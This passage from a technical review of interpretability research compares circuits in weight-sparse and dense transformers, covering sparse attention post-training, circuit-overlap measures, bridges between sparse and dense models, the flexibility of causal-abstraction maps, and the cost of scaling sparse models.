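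Agreement among sparse models doesn't show that dense models learn the same circuit either. If weight decay makes dense models more alike, a strong limit on weights might do the same for sparse ones. Ten sparse models with the same circuit would show that the constraint reliably leads to that circuit, but a dense model could still reliably learn a different one.

Modular addition roughly illustrates how a limit on nonzero weights might change what a network learns. Suppose each circle takes up two channels of a sparse network's residual stream. With a modulus of 59, each circle then needs 118 nonzero embedding weights, so 3 circles need 354 and all 29 need 3,422. Dense networks have no such limit, so sparse training might produce fewer circles, which would keep the steps the same but leave a smaller gap between the scores of right and wrong answers. Sparse training might instead place the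 numbers along a line, which needs only one channel and 59 weights. Zhong and colleagues found line-like embeddings in some of their dense networks. A sparse network with such embeddings would have to add the numbers in a different way.

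## How much sparse and dense circuits overlap

Researchers can compare a sparse and a dense model by extracting a circuit from each for the same task and counting the shared parts, but few have done so. In the two most direct comparisons, both on language models, most of the finer parts differed. But two models can take the same steps with few shared parts, or share most of their parts and use them differently.

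### Making a trained model's attention sparse

In *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training*, Draye, Lei and colleagues (2025) took ordinary trained models and trained them further with a penalty on attention. The penalty reduces the number of links between tokens, but nearly all the weights stay nonzero, so Gao and colleagues would still call these models dense. An "attention edge" here is a link from one token position to another within one head, rather than an individual weight.

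An ordinary head gives every earlier token some share of its attention, however small. Draye and colleagues add a gate to each link. When position i looks back at position j, the gate is

Aᵢⱼ = 1 with probability σ(qᵢ · kⱼ), and 0 otherwise

where q is the query, k is the key and σ is the sigmoid function. The head's output at position i is then

Σⱼ Aᵢⱼ · softmaxⱼ(qᵢ · kⱼ / √d) · vⱼ

where v is the value and d is the length of the key vector. A closed gate removes a link completely. The head doesn't scale up the remaining shares to compensate, so it can close all its gates and write nothing.

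The expected number of open gates in a layer, E|A|, is the sum of σ(qᵢ · kⱼ) over all pairs of positions. Training solves

minimise Σ E|A| over all layers, subject to CE ≤ τ

where CE is the prediction loss and τ is a ceiling slightly above the original model's loss. In practice, it minimises Σ E|A| + λ(CE − τ) and adjusts λ along the way. When the loss is below the ceiling, λ falls and closing gates takes priority. When the loss is above it, λ rises and prediction takes priority. The model therefore loses as many links as it can spare at a nearly fixed loss.

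A model can do without almost all of its attention edges. GPT-2 kept 0.22% of them while its loss rose from 3.48 to about 3.50, and OLMo-7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters, kept 0.44% while its loss rose from 2.25 to about 2.29. At these losses, the two models give the correct token about 2% and 4% less probability, respectively. On a 64-token text, the average head in the sparse GPT-2 uses fewer than ten edges in total.

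Circuits also became smaller in the sparse models. Draye and colleagues used activation patching to rank heads by their effect on the answer, then kept the fewest top-ranked heads that accounted for 90% of the model's preference for the right answer. On a prompt that repeats a string of letters, the original GPT-2 needed 61 of its 144 heads, while the sparse version needed 9, mostly clean induction heads. On the other tasks, some of which were run on OLMo, the sparse models needed 1.4 to 4.5 times fewer heads and 5.4 to 97 times fewer attention edges.

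### Whether the sparse version keeps the original circuit

The sparse GPT-2 started from the dense model's weights, so a head in one model has an obvious counterpart in the other. On two tasks, choosing the right name and choosing a year later than a given year, the models shared about 40–50% of their most important heads. They shared far fewer edges. Across 300 ordinary texts, 5–10% of a sparse head's edges were also among the strongest in its dense counterpart, compared with 2–5% for randomly paired heads.

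Draye and colleagues interpret this as reorganisation. They say they never aimed to preserve the dense model's circuit, which they consider too spread out to interpret, and that differences between the circuits are "not a failure mode". This is reasonable if the goal is a readable replacement. But the sparse model's circuit may be partly new, which would limit what someone can learn from it about the original model.

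The figure for heads is hard to judge because Draye and colleagues don't specify how many top heads they compared or what overlap to expect by chance. Two random sets of k heads out of 144 share k/144 of their members on average. That is 7% for sets of 10 but 42% for sets of 61, the number of heads the dense model needed for copying. An overlap of 40–50% would therefore be well above chance for sets of 10 but close to chance for sets of 61.

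The figure for edges may exaggerate how much changed. In the later layers of the original GPT-2, heads direct much of their attention to the first token. This attention nearly disappears in the sparse version, presumably because a head can now close its gates when it has no useful information to move. Many of a dense head's strongest edges may therefore be idle ones that the sparse head doesn't need. Repeating the comparison without the first token would show how many of the useful edges remain.

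GPT-2 also had 1.2 million additional training steps, which could have rearranged its circuits even without the gates. In *Sparse but Not Simpler*, Zhang (2026) compared dense and pruned image classifiers, and controlled for extra training by also fine-tuning a dense model without pruning it. Fine-tuning alone changed measures of individual neurons about as much as pruning did. Draye and colleagues report no such control for their circuit overlap, so we can't attribute all of the reorganisation to sparsity.

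Zhang also tested whether a dense circuit matters in a pruned model. He deleted 70% of the classifier's weights without retraining it, then restored some of them for one type of image at a time. Restoring weights in the dense model's circuit for that type undid most of the damage to the classifier's performance on it. Restoring the same number of weights elsewhere undid far less. The pruned classifier therefore still depended on the dense circuit, but the result doesn't show whether a model keeps the same circuit when training can reorganise it.

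### Diffuse and selective addition

Draye and colleagues also trained two toy transformers from scratch to add two-digit numbers, one with the sparsity penalty and one without. Each had four layers with one head per layer. Both could give the correct sum, but their attention looked very different.

In the sparse model, each digit of the answer first attends to the digits it needs. For 47 + 38, the last digit attends to 7 and 8, and the one before it attends to 4 and 3. In the next layer, the model attends to the carry only if there is one. This closely resembles how children learn to add at school. The dense model spreads its attention across all the tokens in several layers, and no such method is visible in its attention patterns.

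The diffuse model may still have used one, since attention patterns don't show what a model does with the information it gathers. A head that attends evenly to every digit can pass on all of them if the digits occupy different directions in the residual stream. Later MLP layers could then add the right pairs of digits and carry the one. The model could also have added the numbers in a quite different way.

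### Measuring overlap

The usual score for comparing two sets is the Jaccard index, the number of items they share divided by the number of distinct items in the two sets combined:

J(A, B) = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

Suppose one circuit uses heads 1, 2, 3 and 4 and another uses heads 3, 4, 5 and 6. They share two of the six distinct heads, so the index is 2/6 = 0.33, even though each circuit shares half of its heads with the other. Two lists of ten items have an index of 3/17 = 0.18 if they share three items and 8/12 = 0.67 if they share eight.

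Sheng and Fu (2026), in *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared*, used this index on models that write proofs in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check each step. A prompt lists some facts with their proofs, followed by a goal, and the model has to predict the next step. For example, given proofs of p and q, it might have to prove "(p and q) or r". With no proof of r, it has to choose the left side and then combine the two proofs. Four of the nine tasks need one rule and the other five combine rules.

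The transformers had eight layers with 128 heads each. Some were dense, and in others Sheng and Fu forced 25%, 50%, 75% or 90% of the weights to zero, following Gao and colleagues' method. After supervised training and then reinforcement learning, the dense models were right about 94% of the time and the 75%-sparse ones about 97%. Sheng and Fu mainly compare one dense model with one 75%-sparse model. The latter is only mildly sparse, with a quarter of its weights nonzero, compared with a thousandth in Gao and colleagues' sparsest models.

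The circuits are also much too large to read the way one can read the string-closing circuit. In models that Sheng and Fu trained on more varied prompts, the most compact type of circuit contained an average of 51% to 78% of the available neurons and attention channels, depending on the training. So although the study compares sparse circuits with dense ones, it hardly compares readable circuits with unreadable ones.

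### Overlap between groups of connections

Sheng and Fu grouped each circuit's connections by layer, by the type of component at each end, and by whether those components also belong to the circuits for simpler tasks. They compared the ten highest-scoring groups in each model. For prompts that both models solved, the Jaccard index was 0.163, or slightly fewer than three shared groups out of ten.

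Drawing groups at random, with higher-scoring groups more likely to be picked, gave an estimated chance overlap of 0.155. The real overlap was barely higher. This baseline is demanding because random draws also tend to agree if the same groups score high in both models. Drawing all groups with equal probability gave 0.126.

The pair in the main comparison also had the lowest overlap of the four dense-sparse pairs:

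| Dense model compared with | Overlap | Random baseline |
|---|---|---|
| 25% sparse | 0.287 | 0.215 |
| 50% sparse | 0.326 | 0.186 |
| 75% sparse | 0.163 | 0.155 |
| 90% sparse | 0.167 | 0.109 |

Each row comes from a single pair of models, too few to show how overlap changes with sparsity. Still, three of the four pairs shared noticeably more than the baseline, so the main result shouldn't be generalized to all sparse and dense models.

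A more useful comparison is between two dense models that differ only in their random seed. Their overlap averaged 0.363, more than twice that of the dense and 75%-sparse pair. This is some evidence that sparsity changes a circuit's structure more than a new seed does. However, the dense and 50%-sparse pair overlapped almost as much as two dense models, at 0.326. Pairs of 75%-sparse models overlapped more than pairs of dense models, at 0.549, which fits the earlier suggestion that a strong constraint might make models more like each other without making them like dense ones.

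Raw overlap scores can mislead when models have different sizes, because the overlap expected by chance also differs. In a separate test before reinforcement learning, dense and sparse models overlapped by about 0.14 with eight layers and about 0.41 with four. Random groups would have overlapped by about 0.14 and 0.39 respectively, so neither pair clearly shared more than chance.

### Overlap between heads

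At first, the important attention heads seemed to overlap much more between the models. Sheng and Fu counted the circuit's connections through each head and compared each model's ten heads with the highest counts. The index was 0.666, or about eight shared heads out of ten.

Almost all of this agreement came from how the software broke ties. Many heads had the same number of connections, and the software selected among them in numerical order. If the same 40 heads tie for ten places in two models, this rule selects the same ten in both, even though nothing about the models favours those ten. When Sheng and Fu broke ties at random, with the same models and circuits, the index fell to 0.028, which is an overlap of about half a head out of ten.

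In another pair of models, they ranked the 1,024 heads by a more meaningful measure, how much the loss changed when they mean-ablated each head in turn. The top-ten lists had a mean index of 0.00585 over nine tasks, compared with about 0.005 for two random lists. We get the same mean if the lists share one head on one task and none on the other eight.

But this dense model did poorly on some of the nine tasks. On three of the five that combine rules, it got 30% to 54% of the answers exactly right, while the sparse model got at least 97%. We have little reason to expect a shared circuit for a task that only one model can do.

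### Renumbered parts

There is a more basic reason not to expect separately trained models to share numbered heads. Like the order of neurons, the order of heads in a layer is arbitrary. Consider a network that computes

y = 3 · ReLU(x₁) − 2 · ReLU(x₂)

Suppose neuron 1 handles x₁ and neuron 2 handles x₂. If we swap the two neurons along with their weights, neuron 2 now handles x₁. The Jaccard index between the old and new circuits for x₁ is zero, even though the network's output hasn't changed.

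The heads in a 128-head layer can be put in more than 10²¹⁵ orders, and nothing makes models that start from different random weights end up with the same one. Suppose two models used the same algorithm, with their ten most important heads spread evenly over the same eight layers but numbered at random within each layer. Across nine tasks, we would expect their lists to share about one head in total. Sheng and Fu found about that much overlap, so two models with identical algorithms could produce their result.

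Starting from the same weights might keep the numbering aligned. The models in the main comparison both used training seed 123, but Sheng and Fu don't say whether the two models had the same initial weights. A shared seed doesn't guarantee this, because two programs can use the same random numbers in a different order. Even if the initial weights were identical, the same role could end up in differently numbered heads after training. The numbering problem is much smaller for the sparse GPT-2, since it began as a copy of a fully trained model.

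The group labels don't include neuron or head numbers, so differences in numbering don't explain the low overlap between groups of connections. But the labels do include layer numbers. If the sparse model looks up a proof in layer 3 and the dense model does so in layer 4, the same step is assigned to different groups. The labels also depend on the circuits for simpler tasks, so a difference in those circuits can give otherwise similar groups different labels.

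Circuits for the same task can overlap very little even within one model. Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026), in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, extracted circuits from GPT-2 small for matching a verb to its subject. The circuits for different phrasings fell into two groups that shared almost no edges. Sparse training didn't clearly solve this problem. Comparing a sparse model on one phrasing with a dense model on another could therefore give an overlap score near zero for reasons that have little to do with sparsity. Even with identical prompts, we might not be comparing corresponding circuits, because several circuits in one network can pass the same test.

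High overlap can also mislead. In *Mechanistic Failure Modes of Weight Pruning in Transformer Language Models* (2026), pruning sometimes disabled or inverted a known circuit while leaving its components in place. For example, a head that raised the correct name's score before pruning might lower it afterward. The original and pruned circuits would contain the same components, so their Jaccard index would be 1 even though their effects were opposite.

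Low overlap is therefore evidence that two models don't share an implementation, but they may still share an algorithm.

### Comparing roles instead of numbers

A better comparison would identify parts by what they do. *Represented Is Not Computed* (2026) comes closer to this by comparing the routes along which attention carries information between named parts of the input and output. Three separately trained transformers shared 17 of 18 routes. The circuits used about 28% of the possible routes, and three random selections of that size would share only one or two. So models can send information along nearly the same routes even though their heads are numbered arbitrarily. But the three models didn't differ in sparsity, so we don't know whether the routes in a sparse and a dense model would match as closely.

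Sheng and Fu describe a similar case in their own models. When proving "(p and q) or r", the dense and 75%-sparse models use different components, but both read from the prompt, select what to attend to, copy it forward, and use MLP neurons to raise the score of the right proof step. This description is so general that it would fit most transformers, whichever algorithm they used to choose the step.

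Ablating corresponding parts of the two models gives more specific information. For each task that combines rules, Sheng and Fu found the nodes in its circuit that were absent from the circuits for the simpler tasks. (They call these "bridge nodes", which are unrelated to the learned bridges between models.) On one such task, proving "(p and q) and r", both models were right 99.5% of the time. Ablating the bridge nodes lowered accuracy to 99% in the dense model and 40.5% in the sparse model.

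This could mean that the dense model reuses what it learned for simpler proofs while the sparse model needs something new. The sparse model also had more than twice as many of these nodes (6,675 against 2,694), which might account for some of the difference. The pattern was reversed on "(p or q) and r", where the dense model fell from 99% to 77% and the sparse model fell only from 99.5% to 94%. The models seem to differ in how they combine rules, but these results don't identify which steps differ.

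Researchers could compare algorithms by changing one intermediate variable and checking how the answer changes, as in the proposed test for bracket counting. The sparse addition model appears to use a carry, so researchers could test whether the dense one does too. Adding 47 and 38 requires a carry from the last digit, while adding 42 and 36 doesn't. Researchers could take the activation that seems to represent the carry in the first sum and insert it while the model works on the second. If the model adds as people do at school, its answer should change from 78 to 88, because the tens digit goes up by one and the last digit stays the same.

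Copying too much of the first sum's activations would instead push the answer towards 85. If a model never computes a separate carry, copying any one of its activations should not reliably produce 88. The test doesn't depend on how the model numbers its heads or neurons, or on whether it stores the carry in one channel or a hundred. Applying it to several dense models trained from different seeds would also show whether a sparse and a dense model differ more often than two dense ones.

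The carry is hard to find in the dense model. The model's attention patterns don't show where to look, and if researchers search enough directions in its residual stream, they may find one that changes the model's answer from 78 to 88 by chance. They would therefore have to choose the direction using some sums and test it on others, including sums where the carry turns 99 into 100 or more.

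## What a learned map between sparse and dense activations shows

To test a dense model for a carry or a bracket count, researchers have to know which activations to change, and the model's attention patterns often don't show which ones. Such variables are easier to find in a sparse model, so Gao and colleagues tried using one as a guide. They trained it together with maps, called bridges, between its activations and those of an existing dense model. If the sparse model has a channel for the type of quotation mark, the bridge gives a corresponding direction in the dense model. They still call these results preliminary in the ICML version of their paper.

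### How a bridge works

In the experiments, both models have four layers, each with an attention block and an MLP block, for a total of eight blocks. Before each block is a bridge, made up of an encoder that maps the dense model's residual stream to the sparse model's and a decoder that maps back. The encoder multiplies the dense activations by a matrix, keeps the values largest in magnitude, and sets the rest to zero. The decoder only multiplies the sparse activations by a matrix.

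Gao and colleagues point out that a bridge can be seen as a sparse autoencoder whose features are the sparse model's residual channels. The sparse model must also be able to compute with these features using its few nonzero weights, a constraint that ordinary autoencoders don't have.

The dense model is already trained. The sparse model and the bridges then learn together by minimising the sum of four losses (leaving out any relative weights on the terms):

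L = L_pred + L_NMSE + L_d→s + L_s→d

L_pred is the sparse model's ordinary loss on next-token prediction. L_NMSE measures how well the bridges translate:

L_NMSE = Σᵢ [NMSE(fᵢ(hᵢᵈ), hᵢˢ) + NMSE(gᵢ(hᵢˢ), hᵢᵈ)]

Here hᵢᵈ and hᵢˢ are the dense and sparse activations before block i on the same text, fᵢ is the encoder and gᵢ is the decoder. NMSE is the squared error relative to the size of the target.

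The other two losses come from hybrid passes, in which one model starts processing a text and the other finishes:

- L_d→s = Σᵢ KL(yᵈ, output of the sparse model from block i onwards, given fᵢ(hᵢᵈ))
- L_s→d = Σᵢ KL(yᵈ, output of the dense model from block i onwards, given gᵢ(hᵢˢ))

In both cases, the target yᵈ is the dense model's normal prediction. KL measures how far one set of probabilities is from another, and is zero when they are identical. If the dense model gives two tokens probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 and the hybrid gives them 0.6 and 0.4, the KL is 0.9 · ln(0.9/0.6) + 0.1 · ln(0.1/0.4), or about 0.23.

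With eight blocks, there are 2⁸ = 256 ways to assign each block to one model or the other. Gao and colleagues would ideally train on all of them, but they use only the 16 passes that switch models once (eight places to switch, in two directions). Replacing one block in the middle of the dense model with its sparse counterpart would be the most direct check that the two blocks do the same job, but it takes two switches, so training never includes it.

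Even so, the losses demand much more than matching outputs. If the translation errors are close to zero, then encoding the dense activations and running a sparse block gives nearly the same result as running the dense block and encoding afterwards:

Mᵢˢ(fᵢ(h)) ≈ fᵢ₊₁(Mᵢᵈ(h))

where Mᵢˢ and Mᵢᵈ are the sparse and dense versions of block i and h is an activation that the dense model has on ordinary text. The models have to be at corresponding stages after every block.

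A good bridge is also limited evidence about other models. The sparse model learned to match one particular dense model, so their agreement isn't evidence that sparse and dense models arrive at the same algorithm independently.

### Steering the dense model

Gao and colleagues tested the bridges by changing one channel in the sparse model and carrying the change across. They first pruned the sparse model on a task, then chose a channel by hand that mattered when they ablated it and seemed to encode a recognisable feature. At each token t, the change to the dense model is

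Δₜ = s · r · (x′ₜ − xₜ) · w

Here xₜ is the channel's activation on the prompt, x′ₜ is its activation on the opposite prompt, and w is the list of weights that connects the channel to the dense model. The factor r corrects for a difference in scale between the two residual streams. The steering strength s runs from 0 (no change) to 1.

Suppose the channel is 2 at an opening double quote and −1.5 at an opening single quote, and its first three weights are 0.2, −0.1 and 0.4. If s and r are both 1, moving the channel from the double-quote value to the single-quote value changes the first three numbers in the dense activation by −0.7, 0.35 and −1.4. The map can only move the dense activation along one fixed direction, by an amount that depends on the token.

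The first test used the string-closing task. One channel before the sparse model's last attention block distinguished double from single quotes. The researchers gave the dense model a double-quoted string and moved this channel towards its single-quote value. The dense model's probability of closing the string with a single quote rose steeply.

The second test used a task in which a colon follows `while True` but a new line follows `return True`. It used a different sparse model, bridged to the same dense one. In the sparse model, one channel before the last MLP block was strongly negative throughout lines beginning with `if`, `while` or `except`, all of which end in a colon. On a prompt ending in `return True`, moving this channel towards its `while True` value raised the dense model's probability of predicting a colon, but less steeply than in the first test. Gao and colleagues describe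 this as consistent with a partial edit.

The weaker effect may be partly due to where the edit is applied. According to the paper's appendix, the edit changes the next block's input but not the residual stream itself. In the colon test, the next block is the last one, so anything earlier blocks have added to the stream in favour of a new line still reaches the final matrix. The feature may also be spread over other channels that the edit didn't change. With two tests on hand-picked channels, we can't tell how often mapped edits succeed.

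### What a successful edit implies

The quote result shows that the dense model's last layers respond to the mapped direction in the expected way, and a random direction probably wouldn't work as well. But the result doesn't show how the model computed the type of quote, or that it keeps the type as a separate variable.

Suppose the dense network uses the direct sum from earlier, the sparse one uses the tree of partial sums, and both keep the original eight numbers in their residual streams. After the tree's first layer, the sparse network's stream also contains four pair sums. An encoder can compute these pair sums from the dense network's stream, and a decoder can recover the eight numbers from the sparse network's stream. If the encoder is allowed to keep all twelve values, every bridge loss at this point is zero, even though the dense network never computes a pair sum.

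We might expect an edit to reveal the difference, but it may not. The pair sum p always equals x₁ + x₂ on real inputs, so the decoder can rebuild x₁ and x₂ in many equally accurate ways. The one with the smallest weights is

- x̂₁ = ⅔x₁ − ⅓x₂ + ⅓p
- x̂₂ = −⅓x₁ + ⅔x₂ + ⅓p

With the same inputs as before, the first pair sum is 3 + 1 = 4. Changing it to 0 lowers the tree's total from 31 to 27. The decoder turns this edit into a change of −4/3 in each of the first two numbers, which lowers the dense network's total to about 28.3. The edit therefore has two thirds of its expected effect, even though the dense network has no variable for the pair sum. Another decoder, which rebuilds x₁ as p − x₂, is just as accurate on real inputs and would lower the total to exactly 27.

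A partial effect like the one in the colon test could therefore mean either that the edit changed part of a real variable or that the dense model has no single variable for the property. It also helps to test edits that should have no effect. Once the tree has computed its pair sums, changing x₁ doesn't affect its total. With the smallest-weights decoder, the same edit shifts the dense network's total by a third of the change in x₁, which reveals the mismatch. The decoder that uses p − x₂ would pass this test too.

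### How much a map can invent

With a flexible enough map, almost any network can appear to implement almost any algorithm. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proved this for causal abstraction, a framework for testing whether a network implements an algorithm. Researchers choose an intermediate variable in the algorithm and learn a reversible map meant to isolate it in the network's activations. They swap the variable's value between two inputs and check whether the network's output changes as the algorithm's would.

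The proof relies mainly on the assumptions that every input produces distinct activations and that some activations lead to each possible output. An unrestricted map can then act as a lookup table. It identifies the input and the swapped value from the activations, then returns whatever activations make the network produce the algorithm's answer, so the map does the computation and the network only turns the result into an output.

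Sutter and colleagues also trained such maps on language models that had to pick the right name in sentences like the one about Mary and John. A model with 410 million parameters began to learn this task only after about 3,000 training steps. With an eight-layer nonlinear map, the swaps gave almost perfect results before training began and at every stage of it. With linear maps, they did so only once the model was fully trained.

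Restricting the map to linear functions is a safeguard, and bridges are close to linear. The sparse model is the flexible part of a bridge. When a hybrid pass switches from the dense model to the sparse one early on, trained sparse layers perform nearly all the computation, so a correct answer is little evidence about the dense model. Passes that switch from sparse to dense partway through are more informative, because fixed dense layers have to complete a computation that the sparse model began.

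Linear maps can mislead too. *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao et al., 2026) shows that such a map can join two unrelated directions, one that distinguishes the inputs and one that changes the output. Suppose the first coordinate of a model's activation is −3 for a masculine subject and 3 for a feminine one, and has no effect on the verb. A negative second coordinate makes the verb singular, and a positive one makes it plural. "The man" is (−3, −1) and "the woman" is (3, −1).

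If we treat the diagonal through (1, 1) as a variable and replace its value for "the man" with its value for "the woman", both coordinates increase by 3, giving (0, 2). The second coordinate is now positive, so the model predicts a plural verb, as in "the man are". Gender seems to control the number of the verb, although the model never uses gender for this.

Sutter and colleagues found such a variable in Pythia-1b, a language model with a billion parameters, using a map only slightly more flexible than a rotation. They also tested Llama 3.1 8B on two-digit addition, which bears directly on the carry test proposed earlier. They could not find a carry in this model with rotations, but they seemed to find one with the more flexible map. Swapping the supposed carry between sums changed the tens digit as expected with high accuracy.

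Two more checks suggested that the model doesn't use this variable to add. In the two-dimensional space found by the map, sums with and without a carry differed along one diagonal, while the model's answer changed along the other. When the model does use a variable, such as the subject's number in ordinary verb agreement, inputs already lie in the region that produces their own output. The researchers then removed both dimensions from the model's activations, and accuracy fell only from 99.1% to 98.8%. Removing two random dimensions left it at about 99.1%.

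The gender example is clearly spurious because English has no such rule. The carry example is less clear, since a carry ought to affect the tens digit. Sutter and colleagues acknowledge that models can compensate for missing parts, so a small drop in accuracy doesn't prove that the model didn't use the variable.

A mapped edit has a similar weakness. The sparse channel determines the size of the edit, and the bridge determines its direction in the dense model. The test doesn't require the dense model's own activations to differ along that direction between double-quoted and single-quoted strings. The translation loss encourages such a difference because it trains the decoder to reproduce the dense activations, but L_s→d also rewards any direction that produces the right output. Researchers could check for the difference by measuring the dense activations along that direction for both kinds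 of string. They could also remove the direction and see whether the dense model can still close strings.

### Several steps rewritten as one

Cross-layer transcoders, a related method, show how a readable substitute can match a model's activations and still get its steps wrong. An ordinary transcoder imitates a single MLP layer. A cross-layer transcoder imitates all of them together, and each of its features can write to the outputs of its own layer and every later layer. This design is meant to avoid listing the same feature again at each layer that strengthens it. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* (ICML 2026) demonstrates that it also lets a transcoder skip intermediate steps.

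The researchers built a two-layer network by hand to compute (a XOR b) AND (c XOR d), with inputs of 1 or −1. A LessWrong post of the same name gives the details. The first layer has four neurons:

- e = ReLU(a − b − 1)
- f = ReLU(b − a − 1)
- g = ReLU(c − d − 1)
- h = ReLU(d − c − 1)

If a is 1 and b is −1, then e is 1 and f is 0. The second layer computes ReLU(e + f + g + h − 1), which is 1 only if both XORs are true. So the network needs two steps, and it can't compute the answer without the second-layer neuron.

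A cross-layer transcoder reproduced the outputs of both layers perfectly with no active features in the second layer. It used eight first-layer features as a lookup table. Four activated on the input combinations for which the answer is true, and the other four activated on cases where one of the XORs is false. Someone reading this transcoder would conclude that the network computes the answer directly from the inputs. Separate transcoders for each layer, trained on the same network, recovered both steps.

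The sparsity penalty encourages the shortcut because activating a new feature in the second layer adds a lot to the penalty, while letting an active first-layer feature write to another layer adds little. In one common version, the penalty depends on the length of all a feature's output vectors concatenated into one. If the output vectors are equally long, the penalty for writing to four layers is only √4 = 2 times the penalty for writing to one.

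The evidence from language models is weaker. In GPT-2 small, the first layer of a cross-layer transcoder often had more than three times as many active features as later layers, whereas separate transcoders had similar numbers throughout. In Gemma 2 2B, the two methods gave different accounts of how the model recites the MIT software licence. The cross-layer transcoder suggested that the model had simply memorised the text, while the separate transcoders showed general features for present-tense verbs. Steering with these features changed "sell" to "selling" in the MIT licence and favoured other "-ing" forms, such as "publishing", in a licence the researchers had made up. But nobody knows the model's true circuit, and the researchers accept that the cross-layer account could be right.

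Bridges partly protect against this kind of shortcut because they compare the two models before every block. Suppose a sparse model had the final answer after its first layer, while the dense model needed two layers. The encoder would have to compute the answer from the dense model's four XOR neurons and the original inputs. Over the 16 possible inputs, the best linear function of these leaves a third of the answer's variance unexplained, so with a linear encoder the shortcut would raise the translation loss. However, the encoder also sets small values to zero, which could let it compute the answer after all. The comparisons also can't reveal a shortcut within a single block.

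### Testing a bridge

Nobody seems to have published a replication or extension of the bridge experiments. Outsiders could run further tests, because OpenAI has released the weights of the paper's models and public code for training bridges exists. Other papers take different approaches. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* examines single weights without comparing the models' circuits. In *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction*, Yan, Huang and colleagues (2026) start from the dense model's weights, arguing that training a separate sparse model takes a lot of extra computation and may reduce fidelity.

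A useful control would be to train bridges between the dense model and a sparse model that learned a different programming language, or one with random weights. The sparse model's weights would have to stay fixed, or it would learn to imitate the dense model. Some of its channels would still differ between double and single quotes, because the tokens differ. If editing the best of these channels and mapping the edit to the dense model flipped the dense model's answer as reliably as before, the original success would be weak evidence about the sparse model's circuit.

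Comparing two sparse models bridged to the same dense model would also help. Gao and colleagues already have such a pair, because they used a different sparse model for each test. If the two sparse models use different steps to close strings, at least one of them represents the dense model incompletely or incorrectly.

To test the steps themselves, researchers would need to edit every intermediate variable. The first sparse model's string-closing circuit keeps the opening quote's location separate from its type, and the bridged model's circuit looks broadly similar. The published test changes only the type. Researchers could test the location signal on a program with a complete single-quoted string followed by an open double-quoted one. If the dense model locates quotes in the same way, removing the location signal at the second opening quote should make the model copy the type of the first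 and close the second string with a single quote.

Gao and colleagues apply the edit at every token and interpret the result as a change to the quote type stored at the opening quote. If that is right, editing only the opening quote should work nearly as well, and editing only the last token should do very little. The opposite result would suggest that the dense model had moved the quote type to the end of the text earlier in its computation.

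Training may also have fitted the bridge directly to the tested behaviour, because the hybrid losses reward correct predictions on ordinary Python, which contains many quoted strings. Researchers could leave out the three bridge losses on every text with a quoted string, while still training the sparse model to predict those texts. If a quote edit then worked, it would show that the translation extends to a behaviour it was never fitted to.

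All these tests except the comparison of the two sparse models rely on the bridge to choose the edit, but a prediction about the dense model's ordinary behaviour can be tested without an edit. Gao and colleagues found the bracket failure on long lists without a bridge, and a bridged model could make such predictions more precise. Researchers could use the sparse circuit to predict the list length at which the dense model should start to fail, and how many stray brackets in a comment should cause an error. They could then run the dense model on those prompts without changing any activations. If the failures appeared at the predicted lengths, and shifted as predicted when the researchers added brackets, the map's flexibility could not easily explain the results.

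## From small models to frontier models

The largest weight-sparse model that Gao and colleagues trained has 14.8 million nonzero weights. They hope to build readable models at the level of GPT-3, which has 175 billion weights, nearly 12,000 times as many. This ratio overstates the gap somewhat, because the choice of which weights are nonzero also stores information. They write that keeping sparse models readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights remains a challenge. To apply to frontier models, lessons from these sparse models therefore have to hold despite a very large difference in size and several differences in design and training.

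### Why the zeros save so little work

Gao and colleagues report that weight-sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much compute as comparable dense models, both to train and to run. Current chips can rarely skip multiplications by zero, so the zeroed weights save little work.

A GPU, the kind of chip that runs most AI models, multiplies matrices in rectangular blocks called tiles. It copies each tile of neighbouring numbers into a small, fast memory, and specialised circuits called Tensor Cores multiply the tile in bulk. On Nvidia's H100 chip, the Tensor Cores can do about 989 trillion operations per second, compared with about 60 trillion for the rest of the chip.

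The chip can skip a tile only if every weight in it is zero. In a weight-sparse model, the nonzero weights can be anywhere in the matrix, which researchers call unstructured sparsity. Suppose 1 weight in 1,000 is nonzero, at random positions. A tile of 128 by 256 weights then averages about 33 nonzero weights and is practically never empty, so the chip does almost all the work of a dense multiplication. Smaller tiles don't solve the problem, because about 23% of 16-by-16 tiles would still contain a nonzero weight, usually just one among 256.

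The other circuits on the chip can handle weights individually, but they are about 16 times slower. Gao and colleagues found them faster than Tensor Cores only when fewer than 1% of the weights were nonzero. Tensor Cores can also take advantage of a regular pattern in which at least two of every four neighbouring weights are zero. This at best doubles the speed, and the researchers generally got a smaller speedup.

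Training is harder to speed up than running the finished model. The optimiser still computes updates for weights that are zero, which requires multiplying two dense matrices, so sparsity saves no computation at this step. The optimiser also stores running averages for every weight, and the model starts out dense. Training a sparse model with 1.9 billion parameters therefore takes roughly the same resources as training a dense model of that size, even if only 1.9 million weights are nonzero at the end.

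Gao and colleagues suggest avoiding some of this inefficiency by choosing approximately which weights to keep, or by spreading the choice over many steps. They also expect gains from reviving neurons that have stopped contributing. But they think unstructured sparsity can never be as efficient as dense multiplication, even on specially designed chips, because wiring that can connect any weight to any input takes up extra space. For the same reason, they consider it infeasible to use the method to interpret an existing frontier model in full.

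### What the small models lack

Frontier models also do things that the small models don't need to learn, such as handling long texts. The Python models process at most 256 tokens in most experiments, while frontier models can process hundreds of thousands. A mechanism that works well in a short text may be useless in a long one. In the bracket-counting circuit, for example, a second open bracket raises the average by 1/256, or 0.0039, in a 256-token text, but by only 0.000005 in a text of 200,000 tokens. A model that reads long programs would need a much sharper threshold or, more likely, a different way to count.

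Many of the largest models are mixtures of experts, in which changing one word of a prompt may send tokens to different experts. A circuit for such a model also has to account for this routing, which the sparse models don't have. Gao and colleagues would like to train weight-sparse mixtures of experts, partly for efficiency and partly because routing might itself help to separate concepts.

Companies also train frontier models by reinforcement learning on long tasks, such as finding and fixing a fault in a large program. The model has to plan, remember what it has tried and notice when it has gone wrong. Gao's Python models learned only to predict the next token. Sheng and Fu did use reinforcement learning on weight-sparse models, but only on short proofs. A catalogue of motifs from such models might describe how frontier models look things up and copy them, but none of the mechanisms they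 use to plan, keep track of their attempts and notice mistakes during a long task.

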